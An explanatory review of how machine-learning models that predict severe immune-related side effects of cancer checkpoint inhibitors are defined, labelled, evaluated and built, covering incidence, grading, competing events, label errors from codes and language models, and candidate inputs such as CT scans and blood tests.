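# Predicting severe side effects of cancer immunotherapy with machine learning: how models are built, checked and acted on

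## Checkpoint inhibitors, their side effects and what a risk model offers

Checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that block molecules that normally restrain the immune system, so that immune cells can attack a tumour. US regulators approved the first, ipilimumab, in 2011. By 2019 about 40% of US cancer patients were eligible for one, according to the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) guideline, *Management of Immune-Related Adverse Events in Patients Treated With Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy* (Schneider, Naidoo and colleagues, 2021).

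Checkpoint inhibitors can also set the immune system against healthy organs. Doctors call the resulting inflammation an immune-related adverse event, or irAE. Most irAEs are mild, but some put patients in hospital and a few are fatal, and doctors cannot reliably predict who will have a severe one. Researchers are therefore building machine-learning models, computer programs that find patterns in the health records, scans and blood tests of past patients and use them to estimate a new patient's risk.

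### How the drugs work and why they harm healthy organs

T cells are white blood cells that kill infected or cancerous cells. They could also destroy healthy tissue, so the body has molecular "checkpoints" that hold them back. One is CTLA-4, a receptor on the T cell's surface that reduces the cell's activity. Another is PD-1, also on the T cell. When PD-1 binds to PD-L1, a molecule on the surface of other cells, the T cell becomes less active. This protects healthy cells, but many tumours also carry PD-L1 and escape attack in the same way.

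Ipilimumab and tremelimumab block CTLA-4. Nivolumab, pembrolizumab and cemiplimab block PD-1, while atezolizumab, avelumab and durvalumab block PD-L1. All of them travel in the blood, so they also release T cells that may attack the bowel, the skin or the thyroid. Scientists are still working out why this happens in only some patients.

CTLA-4 drugs cause more irAEs than PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs. *Cancer and treatment specific incidence rates of immune-related adverse events* (Jayathilaka, Mian and colleagues, 2024) links this to where the drugs act. CTLA-4 drugs act in the lymph nodes and similar tissue, while PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs act mostly around the tumour. Doctors still often prescribe a CTLA-4 drug with a PD-1 drug because the combination works better. For melanoma, *Cardiac adverse events associated with dual immune checkpoint inhibitors* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives tumour response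 rates of 57.6% for both drugs together, 43.7% for a PD-1 drug alone and 19% for a CTLA-4 drug alone.

### Which organs, and how badly

An irAE can affect any organ, but most often affects the skin, bowel, liver, lungs or hormone glands. Most have names ending in "-itis", for inflammation: colitis (bowel), hepatitis (liver), pneumonitis (lung), myocarditis (heart), thyroiditis (thyroid) and hypophysitis (the pituitary gland, which controls other glands). The table gives the share of patients with side effects of any severity in three organs. The figures come from a melanoma trial that Larkin and colleagues published in 2019, as presented in NCODA's pharmacists' teaching handout, *Recognize, Triage, Treat* (2026).

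| Organ | Ipilimumab (CTLA-4) | Nivolumab (PD-1) | Both drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 56% | 47% | 62% |
| Bowel | 38% | 23% | 48% |
| Liver | 7% | 8% | 33% |

The liver figure for the pair is more than twice the sum of the two single-drug figures, so a combination's risk is not simply the sum of its drugs' risks.

Doctors grade severity on a five-point scale, the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), which the US National Cancer Institute publishes:

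- Grade 1 is mild. The patient has few or no symptoms and needs no treatment.
- Grade 2 is moderate. The patient needs minor treatment, or has trouble with tasks such as shopping and cooking.
- Grade 3 is severe. The patient needs hospital care, or struggles to wash, dress or use the toilet, but is not in immediate danger.
- Grade 4 is life-threatening and calls for urgent treatment.
- Grade 5 is death.

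Researchers usually call an irAE severe from grade 3 upwards, but the grade doesn't reflect how long it lasts. OncLive's *Chronicity of Immune-Related AEs Drives QOL Burden With Adjuvant Checkpoint Inhibition* (2026) reports that people who had taken durvalumab, with or without tremelimumab, after kidney cancer surgery gave more weight to the duration of a side effect than to its severity. Persistent fatigue, joint pain and diarrhoea disrupted their work and family life. Nearly half of patients who took a PD-1 drug after melanoma surgery developed a chronic irAE, and more than a third still had symptoms after a median of over five years, according to *Chronic Immune-Related Adverse Events Common After Adjuvant Anti–PD-1 Therapy for Melanoma* (Barbor, 2026). A model that predicts only irAEs of grade 3 and above will miss much of this burden.

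### How often irAEs happen

Jayathilaka and colleagues reviewed 293 studies from 2017 to 2021. On average, 40.0% of patients had an immune-related adverse event (irAE) of some grade, and 19.7% had a high-grade one. The high-grade average comes from 43 studies with rates from 1.7% to 56.0%, so it is a poor guide to the rate at any particular clinic. The any-grade rate averaged 30.5% in studies of one drug and 45.7% in studies of a combination, but the combination figure comes from only six small studies with 339 patients in total.

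The gap between one drug and two is wider for severe irAEs. In melanoma, Jayathilaka and colleagues put the rate at 10–20% with a PD-1 drug alone and 55–60% with the combination. In cancer of the womb lining, *Dual PD-1 and CTLA-4 targeting in endometrial carcinoma* (2026) compares rates of 12% and 23% from separate trials. *Efficacy and safety of CTLA-4, PD-1 and LAG-3 immune checkpoint inhibitors* (2026) pools three randomised melanoma trials and reports a ratio of 2.14 between two drugs and one, but this covers severe adverse events of every cause, not just immune-related ones.

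People with advanced cancer have many severe problems that the immune system did not cause. *Differential effects of prior versus concomitant Steroid and Antibiotic Treatment* (2026) pools seven German trials with 693 patients. Almost three quarters had an adverse event of grade 3 or worse during treatment, but only 13.0% had a severe event that the researchers classed as immune-related.

Severe irAEs can be much less common in ordinary hospitals than in trials. Of 680 patients on PD-1 or PD-L1 drugs at one hospital, 48.5% had an irAE but 6.3% had a severe one (*Risk Factors and Prediction Model for Early‐Onset Immune‐Related Adverse Events*, 2026). The gap between hospitals and trials looks smaller for ipilimumab plus nivolumab. In *Real-World Outcomes of Ipilimumab–Nivolumab vs. Anti-PD-1 Monotherapy in Metastatic Uveal Melanoma* (2025), 16 of 33 patients (48%) on the combination had a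 grade 3 or 4 irAE, against 2 of 22 on a PD-1 drug alone. Both studies are small and come from single hospitals. Jayathilaka and colleagues, with far more patients, judged real-world rates comparable to trial rates. That seems fair for irAEs of any grade but less certain for severe ones.

Part of the difference comes from how thoroughly researchers look for side effects. When a team followed 150 patients systematically, about two thirds had an irAE (*Elevated C-Reactive Protein as a Potential Biomarker for Neurological Adverse Events*, 2026), a higher share than in most studies of old records. Those records also contain errors.

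The choice of whom to count can move the rate just as much. *A real-world cohort study of immune-related adverse events* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 9,193 patients in Florida, and 3,665 of them (40%) had an irAE within a year. When the team excluded patients who had no irAE and no hospital or clinic visit after that year, the rate rose to 56.2%. They kept patients with an irAE whether or not they had a later visit, so the higher figure is almost certainly too high. The study defined a severe irAE as one that led to hospital admission within a month of treatment, and 284 patients, about 3% of the full group, met that definition. A model built on these data would predict a much rarer outcome than a grade 3 event.

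### When they start and which ones kill

Schneider and colleagues give a median onset of about 40 days, with a range from a few days to 26 weeks. Among 51,221 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration with a usable date, 69% of events began within three months of the first dose (Qu and Wang, *Comprehensive safety analysis of the clinical spectrum of adverse events*, 2026). Doctors may be quicker to suspect a drug that a patient has just started, however, which would bias these reports towards early events. In a group of 385 patients, only 43% of irAEs occurred in the first three months (*Development of immune-related adverse events is associated with improved survival outcomes*, 2026). Among 301 melanoma patients on PD-1 drugs, the median was 125 days for irAEs that needed treatment, most often in the joints and thyroid (*PD-1 inhibitor-induced rheumatic, endocrine, and sarcoidosis-like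 immune-related adverse events in metastatic melanoma*, 2026). Some irAEs appear only after treatment has ended. A model that forecasts three months ahead will therefore cover most early colitis and rash but miss many of the slower events.

Immune-related side effects kill roughly 0.3–1.3% of treated patients, according to an estimate cited by Jayathilaka and colleagues, and these fatal cases usually come early. The dangerous sites are the heart, lungs and nervous system. According to *A Case of Nivolumab-Induced Multiorgan Toxicity* (2025), myocarditis occurs in 0.27–1.14% of patients but kills up to half of them, while pneumonitis occurs in 2.7–5% of patients on a PD-1 drug and is rarely fatal (0.2%). Pneumonitis is still a leading cause of death from these drugs because it is more common.

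### Care without a model

Doctors order baseline tests before the first dose so that they can recognise later changes. Guideline Central's *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor-Related Adverse Events* (2023) lists a blood count, a chemistry panel that covers the liver and kidneys, and thyroid tests. For patients at higher risk, it adds a heart tracing and a test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.

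Checks then follow the treatment schedule, often every two or three weeks. At Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust, in England, staff repeat the blood tests and review the patient in person or by phone before each cycle, and can do so less often once the patient is stable. Between visits, detection depends on patients noticing symptoms and ringing the hospital. In its guideline, ASCO therefore calls for patient education before and throughout treatment, and for doctors to suspect the drug whenever a new symptom appears.

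Once an irAE appears, its grade decides the response. Schneider and colleagues recommend that doctors:

- continue the drug and watch closely at grade 1, except for some nerve, blood and heart problems;
- consider a pause at grade 2, possibly with a moderate dose of steroids, which damp down the immune system;
- pause the drug at grade 3 and start prednisone at 1–2 mg per kilogram of body weight a day (70–140 mg for a 70 kg adult), then taper it over at least four to six weeks;
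- stop the drug for good at grade 4, unless the damage is to a hormone gland and replacement hormones control it.

If high-dose steroids don't help within two or three days, doctors may add a stronger immune suppressant, such as infliximab, for some irAEs. The evidence for these rules is limited, and much of it comes from case reports and small case series. The panel reached its recommendations by consensus. ASCO is revising the guideline in parts and accepted comments on the part covering the heart, kidneys, muscles and joints until August 2026 (Guideline Central, 2026).

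### What a risk model would add

This care is much the same for all patients until something goes wrong. If a model could reliably estimate each patient's risk beforehand, a clinic could phone high-risk patients between infusions, add heart tests for some, give fuller education to those who need it most and reserve specialist time for them. Doctors and patients could also consider the estimate when choosing between one drug and two, or when deciding on preventive measures.

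Jayathilaka and colleagues see the same uses, but they found no validated risk factor that a clinic could apply to an individual patient, and no clinical evidence for choosing or changing treatment based on irAE risk. A model also has to improve on what the doctor already knows. A melanoma patient's chance of a severe irAE is 10–20% on one drug and 55–60% on two, so a model that mostly detects who is taking two drugs adds very little to what the prescription already shows.

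### Measuring whether a model is any good

Suppose 100 patients start treatment and 10 of them will have a severe irAE within six months. A model gives each patient a predicted risk, which is the probability of a severe irAE within those six months. The clinic flags the 20 patients with the highest predicted risks.

| | Severe irAE | No severe irAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 14 | 20 |
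| Not flagged | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Consider a group of 100 patients in which 10 have a severe side effect and a model flags 20, including 6 of those 10. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag, here 76 of 90, or 84%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The other 14 flagged patients would get extra attention they did not need.

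Positive predictive value falls steeply when the event is rare. Myocarditis affects about 1 patient in 100. Among 1,000 patients, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 6 of the 10 who will have myocarditis and 154 who will not, so fewer than 4 in 100 flags would be correct.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, regardless of how many the clinic chooses to flag. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). Pairing each of the 10 patients who have the event with each of the 90 who do not gives 900 pairs. If the patient with the event has the higher predicted risk in 720 of them, the AUC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

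Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rate of events. If the 20 flagged patients had an average predicted risk of 30%, the predictions were accurate for the group, since 6 of the 20 had the event. Suppose every predicted risk had been twice as high. The ranking would stay the same, the clinic would flag the same 20 people, and every other measure above would be unchanged. But those 20 would have been told their risk was 60% on average, and some might have turned down the more effective treatment as a result.

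## Defining the event and recording who had it

Sensitivity, AUC and calibration all compare predictions with a record of who had the event, so a team has to define the event and find out who had it before building a model. A workable question is "On the day of the first infusion, what is the chance that this patient will have an irAE of grade 3 or higher, in any organ, within six months?" This wording specifies the organ, the severity, the moment of prediction and the time window, which "Will this patient react badly?" leaves open, and it applies to everyone who starts the drug. A careless choice on any of these can produce a model that scores well but is useless to a clinic.

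### Which organ

Pooling side effects from all organs gives a model more events to learn from, which matters when a hospital has only a few hundred patients, but it combines very different illnesses. At a hospital in Japan, Watanabe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Risk modifiers of immune-related adverse events in patients with NSCLC undergoing immunotherapy*, counted 110 irAEs among 203 people with lung cancer. Of the 23 cases of lung inflammation, 16 were grade 3 or worse, while none of the 20 thyroid cases went beyond grade 2. A model trained on "any irAE" gives both illnesses nearly equal weight, even though lung inflammation often requires a hospital stay and thyroid cases are usually treated with hormone tablets.

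Treatment also differs by organ. Among 1,635 patients in Tel Aviv, doctors gave high-dose steroids in more than half of myocarditis cases but in fewer than a fifth of thyroiditis cases, according to Shapiro, Dor and colleagues (2024), in *Institutional-Level Monitoring of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor IrAEs*. One model per organ would be cleaner, but myocarditis is so rare that a hospital with 200 patients would have about two cases to train on. A reasonable compromise is to pool only organs whose side effects the clinic would respond to in the same way.

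### How severe

Severe irAEs are less common than mild ones, so researchers may build a model to predict any irAE and hope that it also works for severe ones. *Baseline immune-organ 18F-FDG PET/CT metabolism is associated with immune-related adverse events* (Zhu, Na and colleagues, 2026), a study from Urumqi, China, tested this approach in 120 people with lung cancer who had a PET/CT scan before starting a PD-1 drug. The scan shows how much radioactive sugar each tissue takes up, and active immune tissue takes up more. The model's inputs were sugar uptake in the spleen relative to the liver, sugar uptake in the thyroid, and the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, two kinds of white blood cell.

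Sixty-six patients had an irAE of any grade, and the model predicted these with an AUC of 0.863. Only 18 had a grade 3 or 4 event. When the team used those events as the outcome, the AUC fell to 0.724, and only thyroid uptake remained statistically significant.

Only 18 of the 120 patients had the event, so the AUC of 0.724 is imprecise. By a standard formula, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.85. The drop may therefore be smaller or larger than it looks, but the result does not support using the model to predict severe events. Zhu and colleagues chose the any-grade outcome partly because it supplied enough events and partly because even a mild irAE changes how doctors monitor a patient. They reasonably recommend the model only as a prompt for closer monitoring.

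Thyroiditis was the first irAE in 20 of the 66 patients, so thyroid uptake on the scan might simply have reflected existing inflammation. The AUC was 0.874 without those 20 patients, so existing thyroid inflammation doesn't explain the result for other organs.

Grade is also hard to find in old records, so many teams use a substitute. Wang and colleagues used hospital admission in their Florida study. Admission is easy to find, but it depends on local practice, and a hospital with a good day unit may treat severe colitis without admitting the patient. Shapiro and colleagues used high-dose steroids within two weeks of the event, but doctors also prescribe steroids for other reasons, such as swelling around a brain tumour.

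### The moment of prediction and the time window

A model can use only what the clinic knows at the moment of prediction. This rule is easy to break with old records, which show a patient's whole history at once. Watanabe and colleagues included C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, measured one to two weeks after the first dose, but counted irAEs from the first dose. They were looking for risk factors. In a prediction model for the clinic, the same choice would be a mistake, because no doctor would have the result on the day of the first dose, and some patients would already have a rash by the time of the blood test.

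*Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020) describes a design that counts events only from the day after the starting date, because the records do not show the order of events within a day.

A prediction made later answers a different question, because some patients have already had the event. In one lung cancer group, nobody who was free of pneumonitis at day 56 developed it afterward (*The dual role of baseline absolute eosinophil count*), so a model run then would have had no cases left to predict. Onset times from Watanabe and colleagues show that this pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

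| Organ | Events | Median onset (days) | Middle half of cases (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 14 | 17 | 8–100 |
| Lung | 23 | 70 | 48–131 |
| Thyroid | 20 | 88 | 43–154 |
| Bowel | 17 | 98 | 59–234 |
| Liver | 9 | 99 | 21–114 |
| Nerves and muscles | 5 | 189 | 112–329 |

A 90-day window would cover most of the skin and lung events, fewer than half of the bowel events and hardly any of the nerve and muscle events. A longer window covers more events but makes the prediction vaguer and leaves more time for other things to happen to the patient. In Tel Aviv, 42 of 43 hepatitis cases came within a year, while most other irAEs on pembrolizumab kept appearing at a fairly steady rate.

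Some studies set no time window. Zhu and colleagues counted any irAE between the first dose and the last follow-up or death, plus those within 90 days of the final dose. A predicted risk of 40% then doesn't refer to a fixed period, and someone treated for two years has far longer to develop an irAE than someone who dies after four months. The team could have avoided this with a six-month window, which would have included every patient's first irAE, since these all came between day 16 and day 155.

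### Patients who die or stop treatment first

Many patients die of their cancer before an irAE could appear. In *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors—Associated Cardiotoxicity*, 29.1% of patients died within a year of starting treatment. Statisticians call death a competing event because it rules out the event the model is meant to predict.

Suppose 100 patients start a drug. Five have a severe irAE in the first six months, 30 others die of cancer at six months, and five more have a severe irAE in the second half of the year. Four of the ten patients with an irAE also die before the year ends. The table gives the one-year risk of a severe irAE under four ways of counting.

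| How the team counts | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started; deaths count as "no irAE" | 10 of 100 | 10.0% |
| Deaths handled like patients who moved away | 5 of 100, then 5 of 65 | 12.3% |
| Patients without an irAE kept only if alive at one year | 10 of 70 | 14.3% |
| Only patients alive at one year | 6 of 66 | 9.1% |

The true risk for a patient about to start treatment is 10%. The 12.3% comes from the Kaplan–Meier curve and the Cox model, the most common methods for this kind of data. Both assume that patients who leave follow-up, for example by moving house, go on having events at the same rate as those who stay. That is reasonable for patients who move, but patients who die can't have later events. Treating deaths the same way therefore gives the risk patients would face if nobody died of cancer, which is 12.3%.

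The error can be much larger. Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, tested a widely recommended equation for predicting kidney failure on 13,489 Swedish patients. Among the tenth of patients whose average predicted five-year risk was 81%, only 58% had kidney failure. Many of the others died first. The equation had been built by treating deaths as ordinary dropouts, and when the team tested it the same way, it looked excellent, which hid the overestimate. With this method, the shares of patients who would die, have kidney failure or do neither also added up to 120%.

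Stopping the drug is harder to classify. Of the 111 patients without an irAE in the Japanese study, 57 had their cancer progress, 38 stopped the drug and 16 died. Watanabe and colleagues counted all three as competing events, so their method estimates the chance of an irAE before any of them happens. But a patient who stops the drug can still develop an irAE weeks later, and doctors sometimes stop a drug because they suspect one. *Incidence and risk factors of immune‐related adverse events* instead counted death and the start of the next treatment as competing events. That choice is somewhat reasonable, because a new drug makes it hard to tell what caused later inflammation.

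For someone deciding whether to start treatment, the most useful definition probably counts any severe irAE within the window, even if the patient has stopped the drug, and treats only death as a competing event. Teams that use a different definition should say so, because the same patient's risk could be quite different under it.

### Choosing patients by what happened later

The 14.3% and 9.1% in the table come from choosing patients by facts that nobody could have known on the first day. *Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* describes the rule behind the 14.3%, which keeps every patient who had the event but keeps patients without it only if their records cover the full year. The rule was sensibly meant to avoid losing people whose event ended their follow-up, for example by killing them. But it removes only people without the event,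 so the risk looks too high. A similar rule produced the inflated irAE rate in Wang and colleagues' Florida study.

The 9.1% is arguably worse, though it looks closer to the truth, because it leaves out the four patients who had a severe irAE and died, the people a clinic would most want to find in advance. A model trained on the survivors would learn only about irAEs that people survive. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026), a study of asthma, excluded patients who died or started a stronger drug during follow-up, and acknowledges that this can tilt the group towards milder illness and weaken the links with the worst outcomes.

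The PET/CT study has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues required at least two cycles of treatment and complete follow-up, so a patient who died of myocarditis after one dose could not have entered the study. Of the 120 patients, 81 died during follow-up, but none in the first three months. That is surprising for advanced lung cancer, but it is what such entry rules would produce. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many people the two-cycle rule excluded, so readers can't tell how much it changed the results.

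Patients who are truly lost to follow-up are a separate problem. *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up* compares four ways of handling them, including excluding them all. Exclusion leaves only correct labels, but the remaining patients may not resemble the ones a clinic sees. The safest rule is to decide eligibility using only what the clinic knows on the day of prediction, and to keep everyone who qualifies.

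### Diagnosis codes and chart review

Once the definition is fixed, researchers have to find out which patients met it. The result for each patient is called the label. The easiest source to use is the diagnosis code, a standard code that staff attach to a visit, largely for billing. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* that codes have a sensitivity of only about 68% for irAEs that lead to a hospital admission. Codes therefore miss nearly a third of these serious cases. In Tel Aviv, doctors seldom used codes for irAEs, so Shapiro and colleagues relied on written notes.

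Patients also get care outside the cancer centre. *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling* cites earlier findings that a single US record system captures less than 30% of a patient's healthcare information. If a patient with colitis goes to the nearest emergency department instead, the cancer centre's records may show no event.

The usual alternative is for trained staff to read the notes, which is slow, and reviewers disagree. Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, asked trained reviewers who were not dermatologists to look for skin irAEs in the notes of 160 patients, and compared their answers with a specialist's. Without help, the reviewers had a sensitivity of 0.79. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.50. Reviewers who had a language model's suggestions,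 with the supporting passages, reached a sensitivity of 0.91 and a kappa of 0.82. Zhu and colleagues took the good precaution of having two oncologists judge each irAE separately, without seeing the scan measurements, and a senior colleague settle disagreements.

### Language models that read the notes

Language models can read far more notes than people can. The usual score for this work is F1, which combines positive predictive value (often called precision) and sensitivity (often called recall):

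F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when sensitivity and positive predictive value are both high. The example model in the previous section, with a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 30%, has an F1 of 0.40. F1 ignores the patients whom the model correctly does not flag, so it can be low even when specificity is excellent.

The most thorough test so far, by Gallifant and colleagues, took place at a single health system in Boston. Their system detects six irAEs: pneumonitis, hepatitis, colitis, myocarditis, thyroiditis and dermatitis. It splits each note by organ and, for each organ, identifies whether an irAE is present and whether it is current or past. It then assigns a CTCAE grade and records whether the doctor attributed the irAE to the checkpoint inhibitor, and with how much certainty. The system runs the detection and grading steps three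 times, and a further step resolves any disagreement between the runs. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, and cost about two US cents a note.

On 263 old notes that experts had labelled, the F1 for detecting a current irAE was 0.92 with three runs and 0.78 with one. The 0.92 averages the scores for "irAE present" and "irAE absent", so it isn't directly comparable with an F1 for finding cases alone. A simple search for 779 keywords detected irAEs as well as some of the language models did, but it cannot grade them.

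Grading was much weaker, with an F1 of 0.66 overall and 0.51 for colitis. The 0.66 may be inflated, because the team gave a perfect score to any grade that never appeared in the test notes. Most mistakes involved grades 2 and 3, and the usual cutoff for a severe irAE falls between them. A newer model would probably do better, but colitis grades depend on how many extra bowel movements a patient has, and no model can recover that number if the doctor didn't write it down.

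The team then ran the system on 884 new notes over three months in 2025, without showing the results to the doctors. F1 was 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones. These scores pool the labels for grade, cause and certainty, so part of the fall from 0.92 comes from the change of measure. Still, the system's grades matched the human reviewer's in only 62% of notes. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to new note templates, a wider mix of patients and changes in how doctors write. All of this work took place within one health system, so nobody yet knows how well the tool would perform elsewhere.

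Seventeen clinical trial staff each labelled 20 notes, half with the system's suggestions and half without, in a random order. The suggestions cut the median time per note from about seven minutes to four. Staff graded all six irAEs correctly in 25.9% of notes with suggestions and 19.4% without. Agreement between staff rose far more, from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other, on a scale similar to kappa. This pattern suggests that staff were partly just accepting the same suggestions. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but their study could not measure it. If the system makes a consistent mistake, a whole team of reviewers could repeat it.

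Labels for individual notes must also be combined into a label for each patient. *irAE-GPT* (Bejan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested older GPT models on records from two US hospitals and seven drug company trials. At Vanderbilt, the average patient had 264 notes, so a model that wrongly flags 3% of notes for a given irAE would produce about eight false flags for a patient who never had it. The best cut-off there for counting a patient as having an irAE was between 6 and 18 positive notes, depending on the model. Precision was still only about 0.41 at all three sources. However, of the 261 apparent false alarms that the researchers rechecked, 22 were real irAEs that expert reviewers had missed.

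### What wrong labels do to predicted risks

Suppose 90 of 1,000 patients have a severe irAE, but a third of these events go unrecorded. The data then contain 60 events, and the 30 patients whose events were missed are counted as having had none. A model fitted to these records will predict an average risk of 6% instead of 9%. If every event is equally likely to be missed, each patient's predicted risk falls by a third, so 30% becomes 20% and 3% becomes 2%.

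The ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUC barely changes. Calibration also looks fine if the team tests the model on labels from the same source, so the error shows up only when someone checks the predictions against better labels.

False labels push the other way, and they do most harm when the event is rare:

recorded rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

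*Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a comparison with diagnosis codes in which a language model had about 95% sensitivity and 94% specificity for immune-related adverse events, but a positive predictive value of only about 15%. If 1% of patients truly have the event, labels with that sensitivity and specificity would show a rate of 6.9%, and most of the patients labeled as having it would have other illnesses. A model trained on these labels would mostly learn to predict those other illnesses. Such a system is useful for choosing which charts a person should read, but its labels are too unreliable to train on without that review.

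False labels also hide real risk factors. Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models*, estimated what effect a study would find for a drug that triples the odds of lung inflammation. The drug would appear to multiply the odds by 1.07, almost no effect, if cases were identified with a published rule based on billing claims, and by 2.67 if they were identified with a language model that read both claims and notes.

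In the sample of 309 patients, every case this language model labelled positive was real, but it labelled only 24.3% of patients positive. Results from notes alone imply that at least 39% had the disease, so the language model missed at least a third of cases. Labels like these are good for studying causes, but a model trained on them would predict risks that are far too low.

Dividing every predicted risk by the sensitivity of the labels corrects for missed events only if those events are a random sample of all events, and often they are not. If patients who live far away go to a local hospital for colitis and those cases are not recorded, a model will associate distance with a lower risk of colitis. Watanabe and colleagues found that people with heart failure had irAEs at about a third of the rate of other patients. That effect may be real, but the same result would appear if doctors attributed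 breathlessness from pneumonitis to heart failure.

To find out how many events the labels miss, a team has to check some patients labeled event-free. Many studies check mainly the positive cases, because those are few and quick to read. Shapiro and colleagues read 1,000 randomly chosen notes by hand to test their first screening step, but did not otherwise examine the notes their program passed over. If two people read the full records of a few hundred randomly chosen patients labeled event-free, the team could roughly estimate the share of events missed and see whether the missed patients differ from the rest.

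## Choosing the inputs and fitting the model

Once a team knows which patients had the event, it can choose the model's inputs, the facts about each patient that the model uses to calculate a predicted risk. A good input helps predict who will have an irAE and is available for nearly every patient on the day of prediction. Few inputs meet both conditions. Hospitals already hold routine records, but models that use them have predicted only moderately well. Models that use scans and research tests have scored higher, mostly in studies of fewer than 100 patients.

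### Routine records and insurance claims

Hospital records contain a patient's age, cancer type, past diagnoses, medicines and blood test results, so a model that runs on them needs no extra test. A set of such models from Tennessee had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76 for three kinds of irAE. Travis Osterman, senior researcher on the models, told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that most US cancer practices have the same kinds of data.

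Patients' records also grow during treatment. In *Dynamic near-term risk prediction of clinically significant immune-related adverse events*, Gong, Agyekum and colleagues (2026) recalculated each patient's risk of a first irAE of grade 2 or higher in the next 30 days, repeating this every 21 days for a year. They built the model on 1,522 patients who started treatment between 2015 and 2022 and tested it on 526 who started in 2023. The AUC was 0.716, against 0.631 for a simpler model that accounted for time on treatment.

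Part of any such score comes from timing alone, because a model can rank patients in their first weeks above those in their tenth month using no other information about them. When Gong and colleagues compared only patients at the same point in treatment, the AUCs were 0.672 and 0.536, the second of which is close to chance. Updated drug exposure and trends in blood tests accounted for most of the gain, which suggests that data from the first day have limited predictive power. The event is also rare, occurring within 30 days of only 2.9% of the test predictions, and the average positive predictive value across all cut-offs was about 7%.

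Insurance claims list the diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions that hospitals and pharmacies bill for. They cover a patient's care at different hospitals, so they can include an admission missing from the cancer centre's records. They often lack blood test results, which is one reason Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning Parsimonious Prediction Model for Diagnostic Screening of Severe Hematological Adverse Events*, used hospital records instead of Korea's national insurance data.

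A US team used claims data to study which patients were hospitalised with an irAE and given drugs to suppress the immune system. About 3.5% were, according to ecancer's *study reveals cancer immunotherapy patients at most risk*. Younger age, melanoma, kidney cancer and treatment with more than one checkpoint inhibitor predicted this outcome. The last three overlap, because doctors often use two of these drugs together in melanoma and kidney cancer. Doctors also already know all four factors for their patients. The researchers describe the study as a first step towards a risk model.

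### CT scans

Most people with lung cancer have a chest CT scan before treatment, so a model can use it without requiring an extra scan. Existing lung damage is among the better-supported risk factors for pneumonitis. *Common methodological pitfalls in ICI pneumonitis risk prediction studies* (Chen, Welsh and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled analysis in which patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of illnesses that inflame or scar the lung, had 5.8 times the odds of pneumonitis (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 10.9). For hazy patches on the scan the figure was 11.5, but the interval, 1.1 to 117, is too wide to show how large the effect is.

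Doctors identified these features by eye in all the risk-factor studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed. Of the 27 that used imaging, 21 included only Japanese patients. Japan has historically had high rates of drug-related lung inflammation, so the findings may not hold elsewhere.

With deep learning, a doctor does not have to specify the features. A deep-learning model is a network with many layers of adjustable numbers, often millions, which a computer tunes until the network separates scans of patients with the side effect from scans of the rest. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning predicts immune checkpoint inhibitor-related pneumonitis from pretreatment computed tomography images*, reported an AUC of 0.918 with 48 patients. *Predicting Immunotherapy-Induced Pneumonitis Based on Chest CT and Non-Imaging Data* (2025) used 92 patients, 51 of them with pneumonitis.

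Both teams first trained their networks on other images, so they needed the few patients with a known outcome only to adjust networks that could already recognise shapes and textures. In the 48-patient study, this raised the AUC of the scan-only model from 0.753 to 0.854. The improvement doesn't show that the result would hold in other patients. A CT model called CIPHER has since been tested on this question.

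### Research tests

Research laboratories can count the different kinds of T cell, measure gene activity in blood cells, test for dozens of proteins at once or look for inherited variants. The review *Towards Predicting Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) describes a study of more than 18,000 patients with 26 types of cancer. The strongest links with irAEs were for CD8 T cells, which kill other cells, and for the diversity of the receptors that T cells use to recognise targets. But the reports of side effects and the molecular measurements came from different people, so the study can be used to compare melanoma with lung cancer but not to identify which of two people with melanoma is at higher risk.

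Studies that test and follow the same people are much smaller. *Interferon-primed immune landscapes predict immune-related adverse events during immune checkpoint inhibitor therapy* (2026) used blood cells from 88 people, 22 of whom later had an irAE. *Olink Platform-Based Identification of Peripheral Blood Biomarkers for irAEs in Advanced NSCLC* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured 92 proteins in 39 people with lung cancer. Two proteins, IL13 and TRAIL, differed between people with and without an irAE at p < 0.05. If none of the 92 proteins were linked to irAEs, about five would pass that threshold by chance on average, so the two findings are weak evidence, although the team notes that other groups have also linked IL13 to irAEs.

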